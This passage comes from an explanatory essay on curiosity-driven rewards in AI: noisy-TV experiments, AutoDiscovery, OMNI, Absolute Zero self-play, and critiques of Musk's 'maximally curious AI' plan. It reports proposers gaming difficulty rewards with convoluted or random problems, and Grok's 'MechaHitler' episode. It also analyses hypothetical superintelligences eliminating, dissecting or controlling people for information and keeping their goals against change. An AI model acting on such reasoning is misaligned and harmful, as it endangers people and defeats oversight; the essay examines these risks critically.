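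More surprisingly, rewarding learning progress led to a worse model than moving at random. This version of the reward compares the error on a frame before and after one training update on it. Training on a frame of static shifts the model's prediction slightly towards that frame, so the error on it falls, although the next frame will be no easier to predict. Hou and colleagues' method avoids this by testing the current model on observations it hasn't yet trained on. Bhaskara and Wang didn't include that method, so their result counts only against the simpler version.

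The paper's own agent trains a second network, the critic, to predict the error that will remain once the world model has learned all it can. The agent subtracts this prediction from the current error. The critic only has to learn how hard a picture is to predict, which is easier than predicting the picture. Its estimate for the random half came within 5% of the true value after 400 steps, long before the world model had finished learning.

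Joseph and colleagues improved on ensemble disagreement instead. They start from a limit on what an ensemble can measure. If the agent's beliefs consist of five models, the most it can learn is which of the five is right, and that is at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. A single observation could use up the whole budget. They therefore replaced the exact calculation with an approximation that doesn't run out so quickly, and added a correction for repetition:

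reward = log( disagreement + noise level − disagreement already explained by earlier steps )

Suppose an imagined path passes through two doorways, the models' disagreement at each is 4, and the noise level is 1. The first doorway gives a reward of log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. If the models disagree about the second doorway in exactly the same way, the first explains 3.2 of the 4 units of disagreement at the second, and the second's reward drops to log₂ 1.8, or 0.8 bits. If the disagreements are unrelated, the second doorway also gives 2.3 bits.

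They compared this reward with six others on twelve tasks, using the same underlying learning system for every agent. Five of the tasks had an action that produced noise. In three noisy MiniGrid tasks, the new reward and Plan2Explore, which both measure disagreement between models, kept succeeding, while the other five methods almost never succeeded. One method had succeeded about twice as often as the new reward in a maze without noise, but its success rate collapsed in the noisy version.

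Joseph and colleagues describe both surviving methods as immune to noise by construction, but in their maze experiment, a simulated four-legged robot using Plan2Explore covered less ground with a noisy television than without one. In a button puzzle, a hybrid method did better with noise than without, and the researchers can't explain why.

Two other results from 2026 are harder to interpret. In Furutanpey and Dustdar's butterfly grid, an agent rewarded for ensemble disagreement caught 1.7 butterflies per episode, compared with 2.3 for random movement and 3.3 for RND. The score measures whether an agent does something useful with a noisy object. Avoiding noise can lower it, because the butterflies move at random and an agent that ignores noise has little reason to chase them. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that its agent visited every cell of a 256 × 256 grid containing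 a noisy region. The agent didn't get stuck, but the result doesn't show whether a simpler agent would have.

### A better reward or a better learner

These comparisons mostly change the reward and keep the learner the same, so they are good evidence that the choice of reward matters and much weaker evidence that greater capability does.

Theory can isolate the effect of the reward by assuming a perfect learner. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off the display. Play mode keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours generated by a known rule. An agent rewarded for prediction error always chooses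 play mode, even if it calculates every probability correctly and plans perfectly.

Information gain only partly avoids this trap. Viteri and colleagues assume that the alarm has an even chance of never ringing and that, if it does ring, each successive delay is half as likely as the one before. Over an endless future, both modes offer an expected total of 2 bits, because the playing agent can also hear the alarm. An agent that cares only about this total has no reason to inspect, although without inspecting it can never be certain that a silent alarm won't ring later. An agent that discounts later rewards would inspect, because inspection provides its first bit immediately.

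To test the claim about capability, researchers would have to keep the reward fixed and change the learner. Several results come close.

Gathering more data over a training run made one agent worse at ignoring noise and another better, as the theory predicts. Bhaskara and Wang's agent, which had a prediction-error reward, began by exploring near the border and ended up spending all its time with the noise. In Hou and colleagues' digit test, an agent with a noise-subtracting reward lost its preference for random pairs as it trained.

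Bhaskara and Wang tested their own reward with three versions of the critic. The final error was 1.91 with a table that learned about each cell separately, 1.86 with a network that could generalise between cells, and 1.74 with a critic that was told the true noise level. Near the end of training, the agent with the network spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 95% for the agent that knew the true noise level. This is the clearest sign that better inference helps an agent ignore noise once the reward is sound, though it reduced the final error much less than replacing a prediction-error reward did.

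Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, found that part of an exploring agent's network gradually stops responding during training, so the agent keeps following outdated estimates of what is new. Regularly nudging the network back towards a random starting point made the agent explore much more of a maze, with the same reward. This shows that a better learner explores more, but not that it is better at ignoring noise, because the maze had no noisy television.

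Burda and colleagues also kept the reward fixed when they trained Super Mario agents with different amounts of parallel experience, but again without a noisy TV. The main noisy-TV comparisons don't vary model size while keeping the reward fixed, so they can't show how quickly an agent's interest in noise declines as its model grows.

A larger model could also change which errors count as noise. Bhaskara and Wang point out that their critic learns the lowest error this particular network can reach. A larger network would lower that estimate for complicated patterns, and the agent would start to study them.

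### What larger language models reveal about smaller ones

Research on language models does compare models of different sizes, though the models don't explore. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. The probability may be spread over many words because many continuations are equally natural, as after "My favourite colour is", or because the model hasn't learned a fact, as after "The capital of Burkina Faso is".

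Ahdritz and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, used a much larger model to judge whether a small model's uncertainty about the next word came from ignorance or from unpredictability in the text. If the larger model was confident where the small one was unsure, they counted the small model's uncertainty as ignorance. If both were unsure, the uncertainty was more likely to come from the text itself.

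They then trained a simple classifier on the small model's internal activity to predict which case applied. It was accurate and still worked on kinds of text it hadn't trained on. So the small model contained information about whether its uncertainty could be removed, even though its next-word probabilities didn't show this directly. This is encouraging for curious agents, because the usual estimates of noise and ignorance tend to rise and fall together.

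The larger model is only a stand-in for the truth, however, because an even larger one might answer correctly where both are unsure. The comparison also supports both sides of the dispute. A larger model can predict some of what had seemed to be noise, as people who think greater capability solves the problem would expect. But it may be more confident because it has learned a grammatical rule or because it has memorised a minor character's date of birth, and the classifier would treat the smaller model's uncertainty as ignorance worth removing in both cases.

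### Tests without endless trivia

Almost all of these experiments give the agent a limited number of things to learn. Hou and colleagues' maze had 2,176 places, and Bhaskara and Wang's grid had 450 learnable cells. Once an agent in such a world has rejected the noise, the only thing left to do is what the experimenters wanted. The tests therefore can't distinguish an agent that seeks important knowledge from one that will learn anything.

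The usual scores don't distinguish useful information from trivia. A coverage score counts every place equally, whether it contains a key or is an empty corner. On the half-random grid, an agent did well by memorising hundreds of arbitrary pictures that explained nothing else. Near the end of training, the agent with the true noise level spent 95% of its time among those pictures, which counted as the best result. It had succeeded in ignoring noise, but critics of information gain would call the same behaviour an obsession with trivia.

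Joseph and colleagues' button puzzle is similar. Pressing a button switches it and its neighbours on or off. A 3 × 3 panel has at most 512 on-off patterns, and the agent's score was the share of them it had produced. The number of patterns grows quickly with panel size, and a 10 × 10 panel has up to 2^100, more than any agent could work through.

Their MiniGrid tasks come closest to an endless supply, because each episode has a new layout. But the agent gets each new layout automatically and can't choose between mapping more mazes and doing something else. The score also counts completed tasks, such as finding a key and opening the right door, and the designers built these tasks so that exploring would help.

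A test of the trivia objection would have to let agents choose between noise, trivia and something more important to learn. One room could contain a television, another a machine that draws new mazes on request, and a third an experiment that slowly reveals a rule governing the whole building. Researchers could train agents of increasing size with the same reward and measure how long each spends in each room. Both sides expect the larger agents to leave the television sooner, but only the critics expect them to spend most of the extra time on mazes.

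## Whether rewards for learning lead to discoveries people value

Systems built on large language models provide a harder test of rewards for learning than mazes do, because the systems have far more to choose from. Some search datasets for scientific findings, some choose which skills to practise, and others invent their own training problems. Several studies compare the results with something people care about, such as raters' opinions, mathematical theorems or standard programming tests.

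### How AutoDiscovery rewards a change of mind

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AutoDS that explores a dataset without a research question. Language models propose a hypothesis, plan an analysis to test it, write and run the code, and interpret the result. The system earns a reward when the result changes a language model's estimate of how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

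To get the estimate, the system asks the model GPT-4o 30 times whether the hypothesis is true. The answers vary because the model chooses its words partly at random. The system then shows it the result and asks another 30 times. If k of the first 30 answers and j of the second 30 are "true", the estimates are

before = (1 + k) / 32

after = (1 + k + j) / 62

The second estimate includes the first 30 answers, so the result has to outweigh the model's initial estimate. A February 2026 update to the paper explains why the first answers are needed. GPT-4o initially estimated a 0.96 probability that health strongly predicts lifespan. After it received 25 facts for the hypothesis and 25 against, its new answers alone gave 0.51, as if there had been no initial estimate. Combining both sets of answers gave 0.74.

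The paper measures the shift between the two beliefs as information gain, but the search used a simpler reward of 1 if the estimate crosses one half and 0 otherwise.

| "True" answers before | "True" answers after | Estimate before | Estimate after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 24 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 17 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0 |

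In the last row, the experiment settles a question on which the model was almost evenly split, but the system gets no reward because it is rewarded only for overturning an expectation. The 2026 update replaced this reward with one that grows with the size of the shift in the model's belief.

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, in which each new hypothesis builds on the findings above it. To decide which branch to extend, it gives each one a score:

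score = average reward in the branch + C × √( 2 × ln(visits to the parent) / visits to the branch )

The first term raises the scores of branches that have produced surprises, and the second raises the scores of branches the system has rarely tried. C sets the balance between them. Suppose C is 1 and the system has tried one branch 40 times with 16 surprises, and another 5 times with one surprise. The branches score 0.84 and 1.43, so the system tries the second one next. Agarwal and colleagues ran this search on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. The search found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods using the same reward.

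### What people thought of the findings

Agarwal and colleagues chose surprise partly because earlier research had linked improbable findings to scientific impact. To test the choice, they ran the search with four rewards, three of which came from asking the language model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. People then rated 1,620 of the resulting hypotheses, with three raters for each. On the scale for interest and usefulness, 0.5 meant "unsure".

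| Reward that guided the search | Findings that surprised people | Average interest | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's estimate | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model calls it surprising | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model calls it interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model calls it useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The result for surprise is impressive, because changes in the model's estimate predicted what would surprise people far better than the model's own judgment did. Agarwal and colleagues call the raters domain experts, but the term is loose. They recruited the raters through Prolific, an online survey service, and required a master's degree or doctorate in a broad field such as engineering or natural science. Still, the figure was similar, at 62%, among raters who knew the dataset's subject well.

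Raters reported whether they believed each hypothesis, not whether the result surprised them. The surprise score therefore presumably counts cases where their belief conflicted with the result. If so, it shows that the raters shared the model's mistaken expectations, but gives little evidence of whether correcting them matters.

The ratings for interest and usefulness bear more directly on value, and they were almost identical under all four rewards. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these qualities are too subjective to measure well. Another possibility is that the value came from the datasets and the instruction to propose a "creative and interesting" experiment, which were the same in all four searches. The researchers had selected the datasets partly for their links to leading publications. Either way, the study gives no evidence that rewarding changes of belief made the findings more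 valuable.

A third of the findings didn't surprise people, and Agarwal and colleagues don't classify these. Faulty analyses probably account for few of them, since about 98% of the experiments were valid and correctly coded in a check of 175 hypotheses from one dataset. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that the system sometimes invents variables that aren't in the data.

A simpler program in the same study shows how many minor findings a single dataset can contain. It listed up to a million subgroups of the data and ran basic statistical tests on them in under ten minutes. Many results were the same finding in slightly different subgroups. After a language model merged the duplicates, an average of 109 surprising findings remained.

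### Surprises that earlier findings already implied

A year after introducing AutoDiscovery, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) reported a flaw in its reward in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*. The system asks for the model's opinion of each hypothesis without telling the model what the system has already found. Suppose it discovers, against expectations, that a drug works worse in older patients. The hypothesis that the drug works better in younger patients is nearly the same finding, but it can earn a second reward because the model starts again from its original opinion.

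Specialists in neuroscience and social science reviewed hypotheses alongside the five most similar earlier findings. Among the hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had counted as surprising, they judged that earlier findings already pointed to the answer for 13 of 44 in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. When the researchers gave a language model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its opinion, the number of surprises fell by a net 37% or so. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but the earlier findings also misled the model, which created some new ones.

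An ideal Bayesian agent wouldn't make this mistake, because it would update all its beliefs after every experiment. Better inference should therefore remove these repeated rewards. But correcting the reward alone barely changed the number of findings that were still surprising given the earlier ones. After choosing a branch, the search picked at random from a list of untested hypotheses, so it kept testing similar ideas.

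The researchers then changed how the search picked hypotheses. It skipped hypotheses whose answers seemed predictable from earlier findings, preferred those least like the ones it had already tested, and discarded duplicates. Together, the changes produced about 41 more genuine surprises in 500 experiments, an increase of 31%. The extra findings surprised a language model, but we can't tell from that whether people would value them.

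*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) starts from a narrower question and chooses experiments that distinguish between rival explanations of a particular system. It identifies the correct mechanism with fewer experiments than earlier methods, as supporters of learning targets would expect.

### Learnable tasks that are not worth practising

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), the best-known statement of the trivia problem in machine learning, is about skills. It argues that an open-ended world offers infinitely many tasks, and that countless dull ones remain even after an agent rules out everything it can't yet learn. For example, a household robot could keep rearranging silverware into slightly new patterns forever and make measurable progress on each one.

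They also doubt that any formula can identify interesting tasks, because an agent that maximises a formula for novelty tends to find trivial ways to score well. They propose asking a language model which tasks are interesting instead. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing should be able to imitate their judgement.

OMNI first measures the agent's learning progress on each task:

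learning progress = | recent success rate − longer-term average success rate |

OMNI adjusts both success rates before taking the difference, to give more weight to tasks at which the agent rarely succeeds. Because it uses the absolute value of the difference, a task also scores highly when the agent is forgetting how to do it. The agent practises high-scoring tasks more often. The language model then labels tasks as interesting or boring, and OMNI divides the chance of practising a boring task by 1,000.

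The main experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. It had 15 interesting tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, and 90 boring ones that repeated a task with small changes, such as collecting four pieces of wood instead of one. Another 1,023 tasks were impossible for the agent to complete. The table counts a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

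| How the agent chose tasks | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the language model's labels | 82 | 14 |

Choosing tasks by learning progress alone worked much better than choosing at random because it steered the agent away from impossible tasks. But the agent also spent time on the repeats and learned only 9 of the 15 interesting tasks.

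The filtered agent also learned more of the boring tasks, although it hardly practised them. An agent that is good at gathering wood for tools can presumably collect four pieces without special training. The labels imposed human taste, but they also led the agent to skills that helped with other tasks. A more capable planner might have found some of these skills without the labels, by estimating how much each one would help it learn later. OMNI's measure of learning progress reflects only recent change in performance on the task itself.

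Zhang and colleagues decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and their instructions gave the language model examples of how to choose. A version that used the researchers' own labels instead of the language model did about as well. The experiment therefore shows that the model could recognise the kinds of repetition the researchers considered dull. It also succeeded when the dull tasks were combinations of interesting ones or the same tasks under different names.

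In BabyAI, a gridworld with 1,364 tasks described in words, the filter raised the number of tasks learned from 4 to 8. In a simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks, OMNI's agent learned 13 tasks and the agent using learning progress alone learned 2. The kitchen result is weaker evidence that choosing interesting tasks helps, because GPT-4 suggested OMNI's tasks to suit the agent's current abilities, while the other agent had to choose from randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard.

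A follow-up system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), uses a language model to invent tasks and write the code for the worlds where they take place. A second check compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive to determine whether it is novel and worthwhile. The check is needed because the model that invents tasks can't read the whole archive at once. It also relies on the fact that judging an idea is often easier than coming up with a good one.

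### Whether human interest is the right guide

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt that it will generalise, because it relies on what a person would want to learn next, and a person's brain and knowledge are very different from a machine's. A task that would teach a person a lot might therefore teach the machine little, and vice versa. A language model also has no special insight into what it is about to learn, since it judges its own training data as it would another learner's. In unexplored fields, it may be unable to tell a promising direction from a dead end.

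OMNI partly answers this objection, because it measures learning progress from the agent's own results. If the language model recommends a task that teaches the agent nothing, the agent will soon practise it less. It is harder to correct the model when it wrongly labels a task boring, because the agent then almost never tries the task and has little chance to show that it was worth learning.

The objection also depends on what the designer wants. Herrmann and Schmidhuber want a machine that keeps improving without human help, and human taste could hold it back. A designer who wants discoveries that people value has a reason to use human taste even when it slows the machine's learning.

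Language models may not capture that taste well. In the AutoDiscovery study, searching for hypotheses that the model rated as interesting produced findings that people scored at 0.74 for interest, compared with 0.73 for the search that rewarded changes of belief. Recognising that collecting four pieces of wood is dull seems much easier than ranking plausible scientific hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues also expect that a system trained to score well on a model of human interest will eventually exploit the model's flaws, and they suggest correcting the model regularly with feedback from people.

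### Models that set their own problems

A third group of systems rewards a language model for inventing problems at the right level of difficulty. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to propose programming problems and to solve them. Each problem is based on a short program, an input and the resulting output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write the program from examples. The system checks each answer by running the code, so nobody has to supply solutions.

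The model attempts each problem several times as the solver. As the proposer, it receives

reward = 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

reward = 1 − share of attempts that succeed, otherwise

If the model attempts each problem eight times, the reward is 0.875 for a problem it solves once, 0.5 for one it solves four times, and 0.125 for one it solves seven times. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for the hardest problems that the model can occasionally solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Another 2025 system, which plants bugs in software and then repairs them, rewards success rates near the middle most, according to *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026).

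Both rewards use difficulty as a stand-in for learning, so a proposer can earn them with noise. If a program returns the result of a coin toss, a solver that guesses at random is right half the time, and the proposer earns about 0.5 without teaching the solver anything. Absolute Zero guards against this by running each program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ. This removes nearly all programs with long random outputs, but a single coin toss gets through half the time. A program that scrambles its input with ordinary arithmetic and returns one bit would pass every time. A solver unable to follow the arithmetic would still be guessing, as with the encryption box, but would never receive a key.

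Despite these gaps, there is good evidence that models can build skills people value by practising on problems they invent. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests, although it had practised only on code. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of its kind trained on problems written by people.

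### When the problems become needlessly complicated

Longer training exposed a weakness in this kind of reward. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove 3,323 mathematical theorems, from school to undergraduate level, in a language that lets a computer check each proof. One copy of the model tried to prove the theorems. For each theorem still unproved, a second copy invented an easier, related problem for practice.

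When the second copy's reward depended only on how often the first could solve its problems, the problems gradually became long and convoluted. More than 80% eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The second copy produced many more solvable problems than before, but they didn't help the first copy prove more of the theorems.

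To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model as a guide. It scores each problem from 0 to 1 for relevance to the target theorem and clarity, and the reward becomes

reward = (1 − success rate) × guide's score

Problems that are unsolved or among the easiest 30% receive no reward. Suppose the solver solves each of two problems, one clear and one convoluted, in a quarter of its attempts. If the guide scores the clear problem 0.9 and the convoluted one 0.1, their rewards are 0.675 and 0.075. With the guide, the problems stayed about as long and as simple as the original theorems.

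The effect on the final goal was smaller. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the model would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the guide and 65.5% without it. That gap is only slightly larger than the estimates' uncertainty of about 1.1 points, but the guided version was ahead throughout training. After 200 rounds, it had proved more theorems than a model almost 100 times its size proved in four attempts at each.

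People also shaped the guide's standards. Bailey and colleagues read the problems from a long trial run and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise the faults they found.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) trained models on programming problems like those in Absolute Zero, but removed the filter that kept invalid problems out of the training data. Training then collapsed irreversibly, whatever reward the researchers used. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats such collapse as the normal result when either the filter or the link between reward and reality fails.

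*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) explains that in subjects where no computer can check the answers, proposers tend to repeat tidy tasks like those in their original training data and neglect harder material such as subtle metaphors. They also can't use success rates to judge difficulty, because nobody has defined success in these subjects.

### How much of the usefulness comes from the reward

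Absolute Zero is named for its lack of human-written training problems. It still began with a model trained on vast amounts of human text and code, and its designers chose the programming language, the three types of problem and the rules for rejecting bad ones. Zhao and colleagues switched off parts of the system to find out how much the reward for proposing problems contributed.

| Version of the 7-billion-parameter general model | Average test score |
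|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8 |
| Trained only to predict outputs | 43.3 |
| All three types, but without showing the proposer earlier problems | 43.8 |
| Full system, but without rewarding the proposer | 45.4 |
| Full system | 46.8 |

The full system gained 7 points, and it still gained 5.6 when the proposer received no reward. Most of the benefit therefore came from solving varied, checkable programming problems that the original model could already write. Showing the proposer earlier problems and asking for something different added 3 points, about twice as much as rewarding it for difficulty.

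Bailey and colleagues tested the effect of rewarding the proposer for difficulty separately from the effect of showing it the theorems people wanted proved. When the proposer was rewarded for difficulty but didn't see the theorems, the model did no better than with ordinary training. When the proposer saw the theorems but wasn't trained, its problems helped until the solver had mastered everything the proposer tended to produce. The model did better still when the proposer saw the theorems and was also trained on the difficulty reward. The reward kept the problems challenging, but it made them useful only when people had specified which theorems they should help prove.

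Many newer systems bring in outside material for the same purpose. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), some penalise repetition, one uses examples labelled by people, and others draw their questions from existing documents. *SearchMaster* (2026), which trains models to search for information, adds checks on evidence and difficulty because a low success rate doesn't show that a question requires real research. *CompassPlay* (2026) works out how practising a problem would change the solver's parameters and rewards the proposer if the change would also help with a fixed set of solved problems. This comes closer to measuring useful learning, but the fixed set determines what counts as useful.

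The evidence on capability is mixed. In Absolute Zero, larger models gained more from training on their own problems, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, the unguided proposer wrote worse problems when trained with more computation, because longer training gave it more time to exploit the reward. These experiments kept model size fixed, so it is unknown whether a larger proposer would avoid convoluted problems or just get better at inventing them.

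## What a curious superintelligence would do with people and resources

The agents in these experiments chose among things someone else had provided. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, could build whatever it wanted to study. An agent's good behaviour in a maze is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with that much power. The important question is then which behaviour would score highest under its reward.

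### Musk's argument that humanity is interesting

In July 2023 Elon Musk, who had recently founded the AI company xAI, argued that people would be safe with a maximally curious AI. He said it would try to understand the universe and would favour humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with moral rules because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and because he feared that an AI taught to be good could flip into the opposite. The writer Scott Alexander, who quotes these remarks in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), doubts that such flips are common. He adds that if they were, a maximally curious AI could also flip and prefer moon dust to cities.

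Musk and his companies have kept to the idea. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that xAI's model, Grok, pursues "what is objectively true about reality". Musk called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" at its release in July, according to Axios' *Scoop*. In a shorter version of the argument, collected by the quotation site Quotewise, beauty is a third value, and an AI that cares about truth, curiosity and beauty "will care about us".

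Musk restated this argument most fully in a 2026 podcast interview. He said a curious AI would want to see where humanity goes. In his view, eliminating people would free up resources for only a tiny number of extra robots, all much the same, and the AI would lose everything it could have learned from humanity. He presented this outcome as a matter of probabilities, and curiosity as the best goal he could think of. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reports that he also wants competitors to examine each other's most advanced models before release.

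### More interesting than what

The low cost of keeping people is the strongest part of Musk's argument. Earth intercepts about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an agent that collected all the rest would give up very little by leaving Earth alone. But an agent that maximises information counts small losses as well as large ones. It keeps people only if

bits learned from people > bits from the best other use of the same resources

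Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objects that Musk compares humanity with rocks and identical robots, whereas the AI would compare humanity with the most interesting thing it could make instead. If robots are dull because they are all alike, the AI can make them different from one another.

An agent that values only information gain could get about as much from a small rock as from the wiring of every human brain. Suppose each brain has 100 trillion connections and each connection takes 5 bits to describe. Describing the wiring of 8 billion brains would then take 4 × 10^24 bits. A 60-gram piece of quartz at room temperature has about the same entropy, meaning it takes about that many bits to specify the exact state of its atoms.

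Reading the quartz would be extremely difficult, but the agent could make random files instead. If writing and reading a random bit takes a billionth of a joule, which is more than current memory chips need, the sunlight that reaches Earth would supply enough energy for about 1.7 × 10^26 bits a second. Each second's output would hold about 40 times as much information as the wiring of all the brains on Earth.

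These figures apply to an agent rewarded for learning the current state of the world as well as its laws. Musk clearly doesn't mean bits of information when he calls people interesting, but a designer would have to turn what he does mean into a goal a machine can pursue, and Musk hasn't offered one.

Mowshowitz also points out that Musk moves between two goals, observing interesting things and understanding the universe. An AI whose goal is to know how humanity will develop can achieve it most easily by preventing any further development. Alexander gives a similar example, in which an AI whose goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system destroys the solar system, because then there are no atoms left to locate.

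Both examples depend on rewarding an agent for how little it has left to learn. Suppose it would take a million bits to describe how humanity spends the next century. An agent rewarded for low remaining uncertainty can reduce that uncertainty to zero by watching people for the century or by eliminating them now, and eliminating them is quicker. An agent rewarded for information gain would gain a million bits by watching and none of them by eliminating people, so it has no reason to do so unless it could get more information by using the space for something else.

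SpaceX's filing leaves the goal ambiguous in another way. It describes the company's mission as understanding the true nature of the universe, but says that Grok builds on Musk's mission "to enable humanity to understand the universe". Only the second goal requires living people, because they have to do the understanding.

### Interest without care

Alexander's main reply to Musk is that being interesting doesn't protect anyone. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Fortune (2023) made the same point with a 1967 short story in which a computer kills all but five people and keeps those five alive to torture them.

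Even an AI that began by studying human happiness would eventually know a lot about it and want to study something else. Alexander compares this to scientists who raised colonies of contented rats, saw what happened, and went back to less pleasant experiments. To estimate how quickly the AI's interest might fade, suppose that understanding people means estimating a trillion quantities, each of which behaves like the unknown bias of the coin. The nth round of observations then yields about 0.72 trillion/n bits. If the same effort would yield a billion bits elsewhere, the AI should move on after about 720 rounds.

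This applies to an agent rewarded only for learning the general rules of human behaviour. An agent also rewarded for learning what each person is doing today will always have something new to learn about people, but it can use fewer resources to get the same reward from random files.

Alexander also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. An AI might dissect a few thousand people, work out the basic principles and run simulations. If crude simulations took fewer resources and were good enough, it would use those, as in a city-building game where each citizen is little more than a set of traffic preferences. How strongly this applies depends on the agent's limits. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from simulating people, but a real agent would learn from the simulations and need actual people only for facts the simulations leave out.

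Alexander's last objection is that a designer who rewards curious-looking behaviour can't be sure which idea of curiosity the AI has learned. It might explore jungles and distant moons throughout training and still turn out to prefer random noise to people, because noise is more complex by some measures. He suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a boring superstimulus, something that satisfies the definition better than anything people would find interesting. The main proposals in the research literature support this suspicion.

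| What the reward measures | What a powerful agent could build to collect it |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | A screen of static |
| Information gain, including the state of the world | An endless series of random files or mazes |
| Compression progress | Boxes that encrypt regular data and later reveal the key |
| Growth in the structure the agent has learned | Simulated worlds with simple rules and complicated behaviour |

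People might find the simulated worlds interesting, at least for a while. An agent rewarded only for information gain about rules has no obvious superstimulus of this kind, but it has less and less reason to keep studying people.

### Why caring about truth would not be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject truth as a goal for two reasons in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Truth might seem safer than novelty because a truth-seeking agent has no use for static.

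They argue first that nobody knows how to give an AI an exact desire, so training it to seek truth won't reliably make it care about truth. In their example, from July 2025, xAI told Grok not to shy away from well-supported politically incorrect claims. Grok then attacked Jews and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, as Fortune (2025) also reported. The episode shows that an instruction to be truthful can go badly wrong, but it doesn't show what an AI would do if it cared about truth above everything else.

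Their second argument covers that case. They write that an AI that cared only about truth would be lethal, because "happy, healthy, free humans are not a particularly efficient use of ..." for producing truths. People need food, land and energy, and they spend most of their time on things that would teach a superintelligence very little. Leaving them free would also slow its research, because an experimenter usually identifies causes faster by controlling what people do than by watching them act freely. Working as researchers would justify people's share of resources only while they were better than machines at some part of the job.

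This argument applies even to an agent that wants only deep laws and has no interest in random files, because telescopes and particle accelerators would also compete with people for resources. It assumes that truth is the agent's only goal, or one that outweighs all the others.

### Whether the agent would stay curious

A superintelligence might not keep its curiosity. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the human feeling of curiosity from its function. People enjoy finding things out and value knowledge for its own sake, but curiosity is useful because it leads them to investigate things that might matter. An agent can do this without the feeling by calculating the value of information, which is how much better it expects its choices to be once it knows something.

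The obvious objection is that some discoveries are valuable in ways nobody could have calculated. A curious person might dig up an odd patch of ground for no particular reason and find treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent can learn from experience how often such surprises happen. If one odd patch in 1,000 hides something worth 10,000, and digging up a patch costs 4, the agent gains 10 per dig on average before costs, so it should dig even though it has no idea what it might find.

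They expect a superintelligence to become better than people at seeking useful information, because human curiosity evolved long before science. For centuries people were satisfied with the idea that Thor threw lightning bolts, and many students are still bored by the mathematics that explains lightning, although it is far more useful. An agent that calculates how useful information is also wouldn't waste time on puzzle games. Offering to make such an agent enjoy discovery would be like offering a person a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. People already open car doors when they need to, and the drug might lead them to keep opening and closing the door instead of getting in.

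The argument is convincing when curiosity is a means to something else, but weaker for an agent that values learning as an end, which is the kind Musk describes. Yudkowsky and Soares write that even an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. But they also imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes, which would refuse to become a happier AI with other goals because the universe would then contain fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an agent that wants only to learn would improve its methods but keep its goal, including any taste for trivia.

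Yudkowsky and Soares present their conclusion as the most likely outcome, not a certain one. They allow that language models may come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as people did, and that an AI its developers rewarded for exploring early in training might develop its own instincts about what to investigate. They are more confident that those instincts wouldn't match human curiosity.

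### An agent without a taste for novelty

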